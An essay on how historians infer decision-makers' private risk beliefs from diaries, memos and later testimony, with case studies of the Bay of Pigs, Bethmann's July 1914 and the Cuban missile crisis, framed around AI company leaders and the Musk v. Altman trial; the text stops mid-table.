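# How historians infer what decision-makers privately believed about risk, and what the record shows for AI company leaders

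## What counts as evidence of a private risk belief

A private risk belief is how likely and how bad a person thought a harm would be when making a decision, whatever they said in public. Historians, judges and commissions of inquiry have tried to establish such beliefs for statesmen who went to war, tobacco manufacturers, the managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger and the executives of the nuclear plant at Fukushima. The answer can help determine whether directors who sold a deadly product made a mistake or committed fraud. The same question now arises about the people who run AI companies, several of whom have warned publicly that their technology could be catastrophic while continuing to build it. Some of their emails, and one diary, became public through *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, which went to trial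 in Oakland in April and May 2026.

Historians infer past beliefs from contemporaneous records (documents or recordings made at the time, before anyone knew the outcome) and retrospective testimony (what people said afterwards in memoirs, interviews or under oath). The two often disagree about how great the danger seemed, and either can mislead.

### Belief, statement, estimate on file and conduct

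What a person said about a risk may not be what they believed. In April 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Jeffrey Friedman's *War and Chance* (2019), a book on how foreign-policy officials handle uncertainty, collects the answers from several accounts of the meeting. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95 per cent. The agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said about 60, and other estimates reportedly clustered around 70 or 80. "Red teams" assigned to argue the sceptical side offered figures as low as 30 or 40. A historian who found the red teams' number in a set of minutes would have a clear, dated statement but would not know whether anybody in the room believed it.

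If only one of those numbers had reached the archive, it would be an estimate on file, meaning a risk figure in an organisation's papers that its leaders may or may not have seen or believed. A later reader could easily mistake it for the view of the government or the president. Obama reportedly said at the time that the debate had given him "not more certainty but more confusion", and he later told a reporter that the percentages had disguised uncertainty. His advisers' figures don't show what he himself thought the odds were.

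A decision reflects what people stood to win and lose as well as what they thought the odds were. This limits what conduct can show about their beliefs, though it seems to be better evidence than words because taking a risk has greater consequences than talking about one. In April 1961, Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro and failed within days. At a review soon afterwards, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said he had known that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, thought the plan unlikely to work. He had backed it anyway because he thought it was the best opportunity the United States would get. His support shows that he thought the attempt was worth making, but not that he expected it to succeed.

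A historian can infer a belief about risk from a decision only after working out what the decision-maker cared about and what alternatives they saw. Say a person values success at B, counts the loss from failure as C, and gives success a probability p. Going ahead makes sense to them if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p being greater than C ÷ (B + C). If B is three times C, any probability above 25 per cent is enough. Someone who expects a rival to run the same risk regardless may go ahead while thinking the danger very high, because they believe holding back would prevent little. Some people never make this calculation, so their conduct reveals habit or obedience and hardly anything about the odds they believed.

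### "Serious possibility" and "fair chance"

Even when a statement is sincere, it can be hard to tell from it how much risk the speaker saw. In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate, NIE 29-51, that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the drafting of such papers. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days after the estimate came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who with his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

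Kent then asked his fellow Board members what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, with the rest in between. They had all agreed to the wording without agreeing on a probability, and it occurred to Kent that they might have done the same in every estimate for the previous five months.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that tied words to odds: "almost certain" for about 93 per cent, "probable" for 75, "chances about even" for 50, "probably not" for 30, and "almost certainly not" for 7, each with a margin on either side. They reserved "possible", without "serious" or "distinct" in front of it, for important matters on which nobody could set odds. Some colleagues laughed at the chart and others attacked it as bogus precision, and Kent gave up hope of making it binding. The chart is therefore a poor guide to old documents, because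 most of their writers had no such scale in mind. Kent also saw a problem for papers about danger. A 30 per cent chance of something grave is highly significant, but a writer who follows the chart and calls it "improbable" will sound far more dismissive than they mean to.

People agree more on the meaning of some expressions than others. The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* reports the numbers that analysts and policy staff assigned to a list of common phrases. Around four in five of each group placed "unlikely" within ten points of 20 per cent. The most common answers for "serious possibility" were 60 per cent among the analysts and 70 among the policy staff, but only 49 per cent of the analysts and 55 per cent of the policy staff came within ten points of their group's figure. The survey's compilers listed the phrase under "No Consensus".

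The Bay of Pigs is a worse case. On 3 February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent McNamara an evaluation of the CIA's plan with seventeen conclusions. They wrote that the airborne assault should succeed, and that the landing should too, even against light opposition. But against "moderate, determined resistance" the supply arrangements would be inadequate, and without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements the Cuban army could eventually reduce the beachhead. The Chiefs warned that they had judged the exiles' fighting quality from "second and third hand reports". In the last conclusion, they gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success" without attaching a number.

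People interpreted "a fair chance" as they liked. The plan's supporters quoted the phrase in briefing papers, and President Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the invasion. When reviewers asked General David Shoup, who commanded the Marine Corps, how he had understood the phrase, he said that "the plan they had should have accomplished the mission". But Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, told the historian Peter Wyden in 1977 that the Chiefs had put the odds of success at roughly three in ten. He had expected readers to take the phrase to mean "not too good".

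It is also unclear what event the odds referred to. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" of success applied if the invaders gained significant local support within the first two days. Someone could think success was likely given an uprising but unlikely overall, because the uprising itself was doubtful. The Chiefs were also assessing a landing at Trinidad, which the planners later moved to the Bay of Pigs. A three-in-ten belief about the first plan would tell us little about what anyone thought of the second.

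Perhaps, though, the Chiefs had no definite probability in mind, and Gray supplied one sixteen years later because someone asked. Kent allowed that on some matters an analyst can honestly say only that something is "possible". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) offers some evidence that people can hold beliefs more precise than the words they use. The study took 888,328 forecasts, all given as percentages by 1,832 people in a tournament on world events between 2011 and 2015, and rounded them into coarser bands like those that everyday expressions of likelihood imply. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the finer numbers had carried real information. But the forecasters had to give a number each time, on questions worded so that a judge could later record the outcome. A general or an executive who never had to name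 a figure may not have formed one.

### What to ask of a source

Historians put much the same questions to any source, and the stories from 1951 and 1961 show what each can turn up.

The date of a statement matters because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to remember having thought it more likely than they did. McNamara's and Shoup's remarks date from May 1961, within a month of the landing, and Gray's from 1977, so all three men already knew that the invasion had failed. For Gray, the bias would push the remembered odds of success down. Kent remembered putting the odds of an attack on Yugoslavia at 65 per cent. The attack never came, so hindsight bias would have lowered the figure he remembered. That he reported a figure which made him look wrong counts in its favour, even though he was writing almost fourteen years afterwards.

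A document's intended reader can affect how candid it is. The Chiefs proposed to send copies of their evaluation to the director of the CIA, whose plan they were judging, and to meet him to discuss it. Knowing that he would read it may have led them to choose a tactful word like "fair". This is a guess about motive, but anyone can check the addressee on the first page of the memorandum. People who write only for themselves, as in a diary, have less reason to be tactful, though some diarists write with future readers in mind.

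Testimony is more persuasive when the witness had nothing to gain from it. Wyden reported that Gray was still "severely troubled" about not having insisted on figures, but by confessing to a bad choice of words Gray also implied that the Chiefs' military judgement had been sound. Kennedy complained to an aide that the Chiefs had sat there nodding and saying it would work, which shifted the blame from him to them. McNamara's statement is the most persuasive of the three because he gained nothing by it: he admitted to backing an operation that he knew his military advisers doubted. Kent also had something to gain, since he wanted his colleagues to adopt a fixed vocabulary, and a wider spread of odds around the table in 1951 strengthened his argument.

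A document's provenance is the history of who made it, kept it, edited it and released it. Walter Poole, an official historian at the Pentagon, took over the Joint Chiefs' own account of these years in 1973, wrote it as a classified manuscript and revised it in 2008 and 2009. Government departments then reviewed it for declassification. In his volume of the *History of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2011), Poole attributes the Bay of Pigs failure in part to "a failure in communications", which is close to Gray's explanation. He also mentions that he spent a fair number of Friday afternoons in the 1970s listening to the recollections of General Lyman Lemnitzer, who had been chairman of the Chiefs in 1961. The explanation may well be right, but it reached print through people with a stake in it. Provenance can matter more than content, as in the long dispute over whether an aide to Germany's chancellor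 rewrote his own diary of July 1914.

Friedman and colleagues state as fact that the Joint Chiefs "agreed" among themselves on about 30 per cent, and Friedman's book gives three in ten. Both rely on the same three pages of Wyden, which rely on Gray, so they are not independent evidence. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, a text from the forecasting company Good Judgment, retells the story from a book by its co-founder Philip Tetlock and has the same officer say 25 per cent, so the number has changed in the retelling. McNamara's remark of May 1961 is separate evidence that the Chiefs were doubtful, but he gave no figure. Shoup, who sat with the Chiefs, does not sound as if he had agreed to any such estimate. The Chiefs as a body probably had more doubts than their wording conveyed, but "30 per cent" is one officer's recollection.

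### How far a piece of evidence should move a judgement

These questions separate good evidence from bad, but they don't measure how much each piece should count. That weight is given by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person held the belief than if they did not. To update a starting probability, a historian converts it to odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

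Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive's company makes something that might be dangerous, and the executive has warned the public about it. Before looking at any evidence, a historian gives a 50 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that the executive privately thinks the risk is high. The historian estimates that 80 per cent of worried executives would give such a warning, and that 60 per cent of unworried ones would too, since a warning can make a company look responsible or its product look powerful. The warning therefore multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 60, which makes them 4 to 3, and the probability rises only slightly, to 4 ÷ 7, or about 57 per cent.

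If a historian then finds a diary entry in which the executive describes the fear, the probability that the executive was worried rises from 50 to 89 per cent. This assumes that perhaps 40 per cent of worried executives would write such an entry and 5 per cent of unworried ones would, a likelihood ratio of 8.

| Evidence (invented figures) | If worried | If not worried | Ratio | Probability, from 50% |
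|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% |
| Diary entry describing the fear | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% |
| Complete diary, no such entry | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 39% |
| Random half of the diary, no such entry | 80% | 97.5% | 0.82 | 45% |

The diary entry is strong evidence of worry because few unworried people would write it. Most worried people would not write it either, which does not weaken the entry as evidence but does make the absence of an entry weak evidence. A complete diary with no such entry lowers the probability of worry only to 39 per cent, since 60 per cent of worried executives would not have written one.

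A partly released diary with no worried entry lowers the probability that the executive was worried by less than a complete one would, because the entry may be in the missing pages. If half the pages were released, picked without regard to content, a worried executive's released half would contain no such entry 80 per cent of the time, and the probability would fall only to 45 per cent. Who picked the pages matters just as much. If the executive's own lawyers did, and held back anything awkward, the released pages would contain no worried entry whether or not the executive was worried, so the silence is not evidence either way. If an opponent got the whole diary through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, and had every reason to quote a damning line but quoted none, the silence counts for nearly as much as a complete diary would. Even then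 there may be gaps, since privilege lets people withhold confidential communications with their lawyers. Historians use the word selection for the process by which some documents survive, reach the public and get quoted while others do not.

The method still depends on judgement. Nobody has counted how many unworried executives write down fears, and people also use diaries to vent on a bad night or to try out an opponent's argument. A historian who guesses that 20 per cent of unworried executives would write such an entry, rather than 5 per cent, will get a ratio of 2 and a probability of 67 per cent. Starting points differ too, and a historian who kept the 5 per cent guess but started from a probability of 10 per cent would end at 47 per cent. With this method, two people who disagree can find out whether they differ over the starting point or over how often an unworried person would have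 written the same thing.

Vague wording fails this test almost completely. Members of Kent's Board accepted "serious possibility" whether they put the odds at 20 per cent or 80, so the phrase is very weak evidence of which they believed. "Fair chance" is no better as evidence if Shoup and Gray could each reconcile it with what they remembered thinking.

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose the executive's former assistant publishes a memoir that describes the same fear. If the memoir is an independent account with a ratio of 8, the combined ratio is 64 and the probability rises to 98 per cent. But if the assistant based that passage on the diary, the memoir would contain it whether the fear was real or a passing mood, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 89 per cent. Likewise, later books that repeat the three-in-ten estimate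 for the Bay of Pigs add no evidence beyond what Gray told Wyden in 1977.

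## Germany's chancellor in July 1914 and a rewritten diary

On 28 June 1914 a young Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and wanted to punish it. Serbia looked to Russia for protection, and Russia was a partner of France and Britain in the Entente. On 6 July Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, told the Austrian ambassador that Austria-Hungary could count on German support whatever it decided to do about Serbia. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and by 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

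Bethmann could have judged the risk of a local war in the Balkans quite differently from the risk of a continental war with Russia and France, or of a world war that brought in Britain. His own papers were destroyed in 1945 at Hohenfinow, his estate near Berlin. In *The Illusion of Limited War*, a reprint of his 1969 article, Jarausch (2012) found no clue in the official documents to why Bethmann, who had restrained Austria during the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913, stopped doing so. Historians therefore rely mainly on the diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler, to infer what he thought.

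### What Riezler wrote

Riezler was a 32-year-old classicist turned diplomat who drafted papers for Bethmann and talked politics with him. He was staying at Hohenfinow in early July. Geiss (1972) printed the diary's entries on the crisis at length in *Weltherrschaft durch Hegemonie*. In the entry for 7 July, Riezler described a long talk with Bethmann on the veranda at night. Bethmann told him that Russia's army was growing fast and Austria was getting weaker. If Germany encouraged the Austrians, they would say it had pushed them in, and if it discouraged them, they would say it had deserted them and would turn to the Western powers. The line historians quote most from the entry is "An action against Serbia can lead to world war."

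In his diary entry dated 8 July, Riezler set out what Germany might gain. If war came from the east, so that Germany was fighting for Austria and not Austria for Germany, he wrote, Germany had a chance of winning. If the tsar did not want war, or a frightened France advised peace, Germany had a chance of breaking up the Entente. In the entry dated 14 July, he wrote that the chancellor saw the action as "a leap in the dark" and the gravest duty.

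None of this gives odds. Someone could have said that an attack "can lead" to world war whether he put the chance at one in twenty or one in two, so the line is good evidence only that the danger had been discussed. The thought may be Bethmann's or Riezler's own, because the diary names no speaker for that sentence, though the next one begins with the chancellor's expectations of a war.

Riezler also made no diary entries between 27 July and 15 August, the days a reader would most want covered, and then summed them up from memory. On 25 July he noted that the chancellor had been on the telephone almost constantly. Geiss points out that historians know next to nothing about those calls. Nobody recorded them, whereas Kennedy taped his advisers in 1962.

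### How the diary reached print

The diary became public during a dispute over German guilt for the war. Between the wars, German historians had argued that Europe slid into war without anyone wanting it. Fritz Fischer, a historian in Hamburg, broke with that view in 1961 in *Griff nach der Weltmacht* ("Grab for World Power"). According to the Leo Baeck Institute, an archive of German-Jewish history, Fischer argued that Germany deliberately provoked the war to expand. But Keiger (2013), in *The Fischer Controversy, the War Origins Debate and France*, writes that Fischer saw Germany as wanting a Balkan war and risking a general European one. Bethmann's estimate of the risk matters much only on Keiger's reading, because if he wanted the larger war, he had no need to hope that the war would stay small.

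Fischer had many government documents, and his strongest were about war aims. The best known is the September Programme, a plan for German domination of the continent that Riezler drafted for Bethmann in September 1914. But a government's aims five weeks into a war it expects to win are weak evidence of whether it wanted or expected that war in July. Fischer's opponents, led by Gerhard Ritter, held that Germany had acted defensively. Each camp hoped that a witness from Bethmann's household would settle the dispute.

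Riezler emigrated to New York in 1938 and died in 1955. His will did not allow for publication of the diary. After his death his brother Walter destroyed the pre-war volumes, though some pages survived, because Geiss was able to quote entries from 1911. According to the notes to Jarausch (1988), in *Revising German History*, several West German historians, among them Hans Rothfels, had advised Walter against publishing what was left. Karl Dietrich Erdmann, a professor at Kiel, spent years persuading Riezler's daughter to allow publication. He published extracts in 1964 and the full edition in 1972.

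Meanwhile the daughter let two historians, Fritz Stern and Jarausch, read a typescript, and Jarausch based his 1969 article on it. A typescript does not show the original's paper, ink or crossings-out, and Jarausch had no reason to doubt that he was reading notes made in July 1914. He did warn that the diary recorded moods and conversations more than facts.

Even after 1972 hardly anybody could compare the printed text with the original, because the heirs kept the papers closed. Erdmann had tried to get them opened. He was also a declared opponent of Fischer, who accused him of editing the diary selectively to make Germany look better.

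### The crossings-out and the loose sheets

Bernd Sösemann, a historian who had criticised the edition since 1974, eventually got permission to check it line by line against the papers in the Federal Archives in Koblenz. Afflerbach (2008) describes Sösemann's findings in *Ein Fukuyama seiner Zeit?*. The diary was a collection of different notebooks and loose sheets rather than one continuous book, so the order and dates of its pages could not be taken for granted. It also contained extensive deletions that the edition had not mentioned, some of them in the entries for August 1914. Sösemann concluded that Erdmann had smoothed an awkward source into something that read like a finished diary, which was a criticism of his workmanship and milder than Fischer's complaint.

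Sösemann published his findings in 1983 in the *Historische Zeitschrift*, the leading German historical journal. Erdmann replied in the same issue, arguing that the diary was authentic and offering an explanation for the deletions that Afflerbach considers plausible. He also wrote an article for the weekly *Die Zeit*, with a headline saying that Riezler's diaries were genuine. Fischer published a polemic that year, and in 1985 Bernd Felix Schulte published a book with the word "falsification" in its title.

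Much of the dispute is about what "genuine" means. Erdmann was defending the claim that Riezler wrote the text, which can be true even if he didn't write it in July 1914. Sösemann (2016) argues in the encyclopaedia entry *Riezler, Kurt* that the original version of the July entries has not survived and that what remains is Riezler's own later reworking. He still thinks it gives valuable insight into Bethmann's mind. Volker Ullrich, in his 1997 history of the German Empire, judged the doubts about authenticity to be essentially unfounded, and Afflerbach agrees. Afflerbach had a stake in the answer, since he wrote the introduction to a 2008 reissue of the edition. To save money, the publisher reprinted the 1972 text unchanged. No critical edition of the July entries appeared until Sösemann published one in 2014.

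Riezler may well have been the only person to tamper with the July entries, but they now fall somewhere between a contemporaneous record and retrospective testimony. The timing of his changes matters a good deal. In late August 1914 he expected Germany to win and had reason to make the chancellor look shrewd. After 1919, when the Treaty of Versailles had blamed Germany for the war, he had reason to make the chancellor look cautious. Sösemann's entry gives no date for the reworking.

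Some features of the text suggest that Riezler kept many of his original notes. An apologist would hardly have invented the hope of breaking up the Entente, or the readiness to fight if war came from the east. In the entry for 14 July, Riezler also recorded that Vienna was weighing whether to act before or after the French president's visit to Russia, that before would be better, and that Austria had decided accordingly that day. The ultimatum reached Serbia on 23 July, as the visit ended. If Riezler meant that Austria had chosen to act before the visit, he was mistaken, and anyone composing the note years later could easily have got it right. But the wording can be read another way, so this evidence is only suggestive.

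The diary's omissions are harder to judge. Stern wrote in 1967 that the most damaging thing about the diary was its lack of passages documenting Bethmann's efforts to keep the peace. If Riezler later rewrote the entries, the omission is more significant, because he revered the chancellor and could have added such passages. But Bethmann made his most urgent efforts on 29 and 30 July, when Riezler was not writing entries, which explains part of the omission.

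The published diaries don't fit Fischer's suspicion well. Geiss, who openly sided with Fischer, found that they on the whole confirmed Fischer's work on war aims. Afflerbach thinks their publication helped establish the view that Germany bore a heavy responsibility for the war. If Erdmann did edit the text to protect Germany's reputation, he largely failed. It would still have been worth checking the original pages, as it is for any diary that other people release, including that of OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

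### Riezler's book and letters

In 1914, before the crisis, Riezler had published a book on world politics under the name J. J. Ruedorffer. He argued that great powers no longer started wars for gain, because modern war would ruin them all, and that a skilful government could exploit this fear by bluffing to win limited advantages. He also warned that a government that had bluffed too far might be unable to retreat, even when retreat was sensible, because of personal interests, ambition or nationalist outrage.

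The date of Riezler's book is secure and nobody has questioned its text. In 1966 Andreas Hillgruber proposed that its theory explained the July crisis, with Bethmann bluffing and miscalculating. But the theory was Riezler's, and Jarausch warned against reading the assistant's books as the chancellor's policy. The diary supports his warning. After the talk on the veranda, Riezler wrote that he was quite shocked because he had not thought the situation so bad. On 27 July he worried that France and Britain might take German threats for a bluff and answer with a counter-bluff. This sounds like the book, either because Riezler thought in those terms at the time or because he tidied the entry later.

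Riezler's letters to his fiancée, Käthe Liebermann, have a better provenance than his diary. They stayed among a family's correspondence, away from the historians' dispute, until the sociologist Günther Roth came across them in a Baltimore attic in 2009. He and the historian John Röhl published them in 2016. Riezler wrote them only for Liebermann, who had no part in policy. However, they begin only after 17 August 1914, when he left with the chancellor for military headquarters.

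In one letter he praised Bethmann for having "staged" things very well. He added that the war was not wanted but was still calculated, and had broken out at the most favourable moment. The Leo Baeck Institute dates this letter to late August or early September, and Sösemann dates it to 22 August. Sösemann's date is better because he cites the published volume, where the letter is on page 124, before those of 24 and 25 August on pages 126 and 129. The Institute described the letters while Roth and Röhl were still preparing them for print.

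The letter's earlier date also matters, because on 22 August the German armies were advancing and Riezler expected victory. People can easily remember a gamble that is paying off as a calculation. By 27 October he was writing to Käthe that the dream of winning on all sides was over. The word "staged" is also ambiguous. On 29 July Bethmann had urged the emperor that Russia must at all costs be put in the wrong, so Riezler may have been admiring how the chancellor presented the war to the German public, not how he brought it about. The letter is strong evidence that the chancellor's circle had considered war beforehand, but weaker evidence of how likely they had thought it was.

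Riezler gave a different account on 21 March 1930, when he wrote to the journalist Theodor Wolff that Germany had undoubtedly played a risky game out of fear. He thought the players had quite possibly underestimated Russia's willingness to fight, and so had taken the game to be less risky than it was. This is retrospective testimony, and it is kinder to the men involved because it makes them mistaken rather than reckless. But hindsight bias should have made him remember the danger as more obvious than it was. His account also agrees with a diary entry that nobody revised to fit it. On 5 July 1914 General Plessen, an adjutant of the emperor who had been with Bethmann and the generals that day, wrote that the prevailing opinion was that the Russians would not intervene.

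### "In a certain sense" a preventive war

Bethmann himself came close to confessing when he told the liberal politician Conrad Haussmann that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". He cited the constant threat of attack and the generals' claim that Germany could fight without defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

Sösemann dates the remark to 1919. Jarausch dates it to 24 February 1918, the date on Haussmann's note of a visit to Hohenfinow, and cites the Stuttgart archive that holds the note. The confusion probably comes from a letter that Bethmann wrote on 11 June 1919 to Gottlieb von Jagow, his former foreign secretary, in which he used similar words and said that it bordered on a preventive war. When Bethmann made the remark to Haussmann in 1918, he was out of office and the war was still going on. The peace terms that made German guilt a matter of money and territory did not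 exist then, but they did when he wrote to Jagow. In that letter he also flatly denied that Germany had encouraged Austria to attack Serbia, which the Austrian ambassador's report of July 1914 contradicts.

So the 1918 remark deserves more weight than the 1919 letter, but it has to be set against what Bethmann said before the crisis. On 4 June 1914, three and a half weeks before the assassination in Sarajevo, he told the Bavarian envoy that he rejected a preventive strike because it would topple several thrones, and that Britain would join Germany's enemies if war came. The envoy reported this to his government within hours. Bethmann may have changed his mind in July, or he may later have described a war he had only risked as one he had chosen, which at least gave it a reason.

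### Calculated risk

Jarausch argues that Bethmann took a "calculated risk". Bethmann preferred that a quick Austrian blow against Serbia lead only to a local war, which would restore Austria's standing and perhaps split the Entente. He was willing to gamble that it might bring on a continental war against Russia and France, which the general staff thought Germany had a good chance of winning. He dreaded a world war against Britain as well and considered it unacceptable.

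Bethmann's order of preference is well supported, but the probabilities attributed to him are not. Jarausch writes that a continental war seemed to Bethmann "equally likely" as a local one, but the only source he cites for that passage is the diary entry of 14 July, which, as Geiss prints it, does not compare the two. The estimate is Jarausch's, and a later reader could mistake it for Bethmann's, much as readers took one officer's recollection of the Bay of Pigs odds for the view of the Joint Chiefs.

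Bethmann's conduct does not reveal the figure either, because he thought holding back was dangerous too. Suppose, with invented values, that he counted a diplomatic victory as +1, a continental war as −1 and the loss of Austria as −0.5, and leave Britain out. If p is the chance that backing Austria leads to continental war, that choice is worth 1 − 2p, which is better than −0.5 if p is below 75 per cent. If he had thought holding back would do no harm, the limit would have been 50 per cent. The more he feared for Austria, the less his decision reveals about how likely he thought war was.

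The chancellor's conduct is more informative about what he expected from Britain. For three weeks he had pressed Austria to hurry. Then London let him know that it could not stand aside from a wider war, and on the night of 29 July he pressed Vienna to stop at Belgrade and accept mediation. This reversal was partly for show, since he had said the day before that the blame must fall on Russia. But people seldom reverse course on learning something they already expected, so it suggests that in early July he either thought British intervention less likely than he had in June or hoped that Austria would finish its war before Britain could decide.

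Röhl takes the harsher view that Germany's political and military leaders planned the war in order to dominate the continent, and he cites the letters to Käthe Liebermann as support. But Riezler's sentence contains "not wanted" as well as "calculated", and much of the evidence for a plan concerns the military leaders, so it does not show what Bethmann believed. Jagow recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight a preventive war while it still could. In December 1912 the emperor met his military advisers to discuss a future war, and Geiss notes that the chancellor was not invited.

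Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility among the statesmen of Europe and declines to rank their guilt. Who was to blame is a separate question from how Bethmann judged the risk, since Russian and French ministers could have been just as reckless whether or not he saw the danger clearly. If sleepwalking means that the men in charge did not see the danger, Riezler's entry of 7 July is evidence against Clark's title, provided he wrote the line at the time. Riezler's 1930 letter and Plessen's diary fit the title better, because both describe a danger that was seen but underrated.

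### If the July entries are set aside

A cautious historian could discard everything Riezler dated between 7 and 27 July and still have more evidence than the heated dispute over the diary would suggest.

| Claim about Bethmann in July 1914 | Support outside the July entries | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| He knew that a war with Serbia could spread | Foreign ministry instruction on keeping the conflict local, drafted on 7 July; his warning to the emperor on 20 July that a minor incident could tip the scales | Stands |
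| He hoped to split the Entente | His letter of mid-July to the governor of Alsace-Lorraine | Stands |
| He thought it better to act now than later | Austrian ambassador's report of 6 July; Haussmann's note of 1918 | Stands, less firmly |
| He did not expect Britain to come in at once | His message to the emperor on 23 July; his change of course on 29 July | Stands |
| He thought continental war as likely as local war | None | Had no direct support to begin with |
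| He acted with dread, as a leap in the dark | Only statements made after war broke out | Falls |

The letter to the governor of Alsace-Lorraine is the most useful of these documents. Bethmann wrote that if France could be brought not only to keep quiet but to plead for peace in St Petersburg, the Franco-Russian alliance would suffer. Riezler's diary records the same idea under 8 July. The letter was in the foreign ministry's files and Riezler did not handle it in later life, so it independently corroborates the diary on its most compromising point.

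Two of the other documents are weaker evidence because of who was meant to read them. The Austrian ambassador reported that Bethmann thought the present moment more favourable than a later one, but Jarausch suspects the ambassador of sharpening his dispatch to help the war party in Vienna. On 23 July Bethmann told the emperor that Britain was unlikely to enter the fray immediately, but he had a motive to sound calm, because he was trying to keep the emperor on his summer cruise so as not to alarm the British navy.

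The evidence for Bethmann's dread in July depends entirely on Riezler, an assistant who admired him and had since rewritten the pages that describe it. Bethmann did feel it later, telling Wolff in February 1915 that the thought of Germany's share of the guilt never left him. Others who saw the chancellor in July give a less dramatic picture. On 5 July the war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, told Moltke that Bethmann seemed to have as little faith as he did that the Austrians meant what they said. Clemens von Delbrück, the vice-chancellor, recalled in a memoir published in 1924 that when he heard of the planned ultimatum on 9 July he said it meant war, and that Bethmann was confident the war could be kept between Austria and Serbia.

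## Kennedy's odds of war in 1962, in memoirs and on tape

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Six days later he announced a naval blockade of the island and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to do so on 28 October. Kennedy had read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of the outbreak of the First World War. According to *The Two Faces of American Power* (2009), a study of how soldiers and politicians communicated during the crisis, he told his advisers several times that the book had made him afraid of accidentally starting a chain of events that would end in general war.

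Kennedy debated his response with a group of senior advisers called the ExComm, short for the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. Several of its members later gave numerical estimates of how likely war had been, which the surviving records do not show anyone in Bethmann's circle doing. Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings, so historians can compare what the participants remembered with what they said at the time.

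### "Between one out of three and even"

The most quoted estimate of the odds of war is Kennedy's own, as reported by Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter and close aide, in *Kennedy* (1965). Sorensen wrote that the odds that the Soviets would go "all the way to war" had seemed to Kennedy to be "somewhere between one out of three and even". *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) traces the quotation to page 705 of Sorensen's book. Nobody seems to have found the figure in a tape, memorandum or diary from October 1962. Sorensen wrote that Kennedy "later said" it, without mentioning when or to whom. Kennedy died in November 1963, so he must have said it within thirteen months of the crisis.

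The figure therefore depends on two memories, Kennedy's of what he had thought and Sorensen's of what Kennedy had told him. Because war had not come, hindsight bias should have lowered the odds Kennedy remembered, which makes a high figure more credible. But high odds also made his success look greater, and Sorensen was writing about a murdered president whom he revered.

Writers who repeat the figure have altered it in several ways. Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* dates the estimate to "during the standoff", when Kennedy supposedly held it, but omits that he voiced it afterwards. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) gives the same range as the odds of "nuclear war", and The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and Ownership of the World* gives only the upper end, "as high as 50%". Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, gave only the lower end in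 a 1997 review and also made it the odds of nuclear war. The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the estimate to historians "in hindsight" instead of to Kennedy. All five very probably go back to one sentence of Sorensen's, so they count as one piece of evidence, not as similar conclusions reached separately by a president and a group of scholars.

### Bundy's one in a hundred

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, gave much lower odds in *Danger and Survival* (1988), his history of decisions about nuclear weapons. He guessed one in 100, and added that "the risk can be very small indeed and still much too large for comfort".

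Bundy was estimating the risk of nuclear war. In *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*, a Los Angeles Times interview about the book, he said that risk was greater than at any time before or since but still fairly small, because both Kennedy and Khrushchev were painfully aware of what a nuclear exchange would do. Sorensen's sentence is about the Soviets going to war. Such a war could have begun with a fight at sea or a Soviet move against West Berlin and stopped before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

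Both estimates could therefore be right, but only if a war between the two countries was very unlikely to become nuclear. The chance of nuclear war is the chance of war multiplied by the chance that a war turns nuclear. Given a one in 100 chance of nuclear war, the chance of a war turning nuclear was 3 per cent if the chance of war was one in three, and 2 per cent if it was even. Few people in Washington in 1962 would have accepted a figure that low. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the first meeting that if the Russians fired the missiles in Cuba, "we're in a general nuclear war". Bundy doubted that everyone would reach for full-scale war plans after a limited exchange, but that doubt was about how far a nuclear war would spread once it had started. Kennedy and Bundy probably disagreed about the danger, though by less than the raw figures suggest.

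Other members of the ExComm also gave odds, at a 1987 meeting at Harvard between Kennedy's surviving advisers and a group of scholars. The political scientist Joseph Nye, who attended, described the meeting in the World Economic Forum's *The Cuban missile crisis at 50* (2012). Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that during the crisis he had thought the probability of nuclear war might be one in 50. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, said he had put it at about zero because he did not see how the situation could possibly escalate that far.

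| Who | Odds | Of what | When he gave them |
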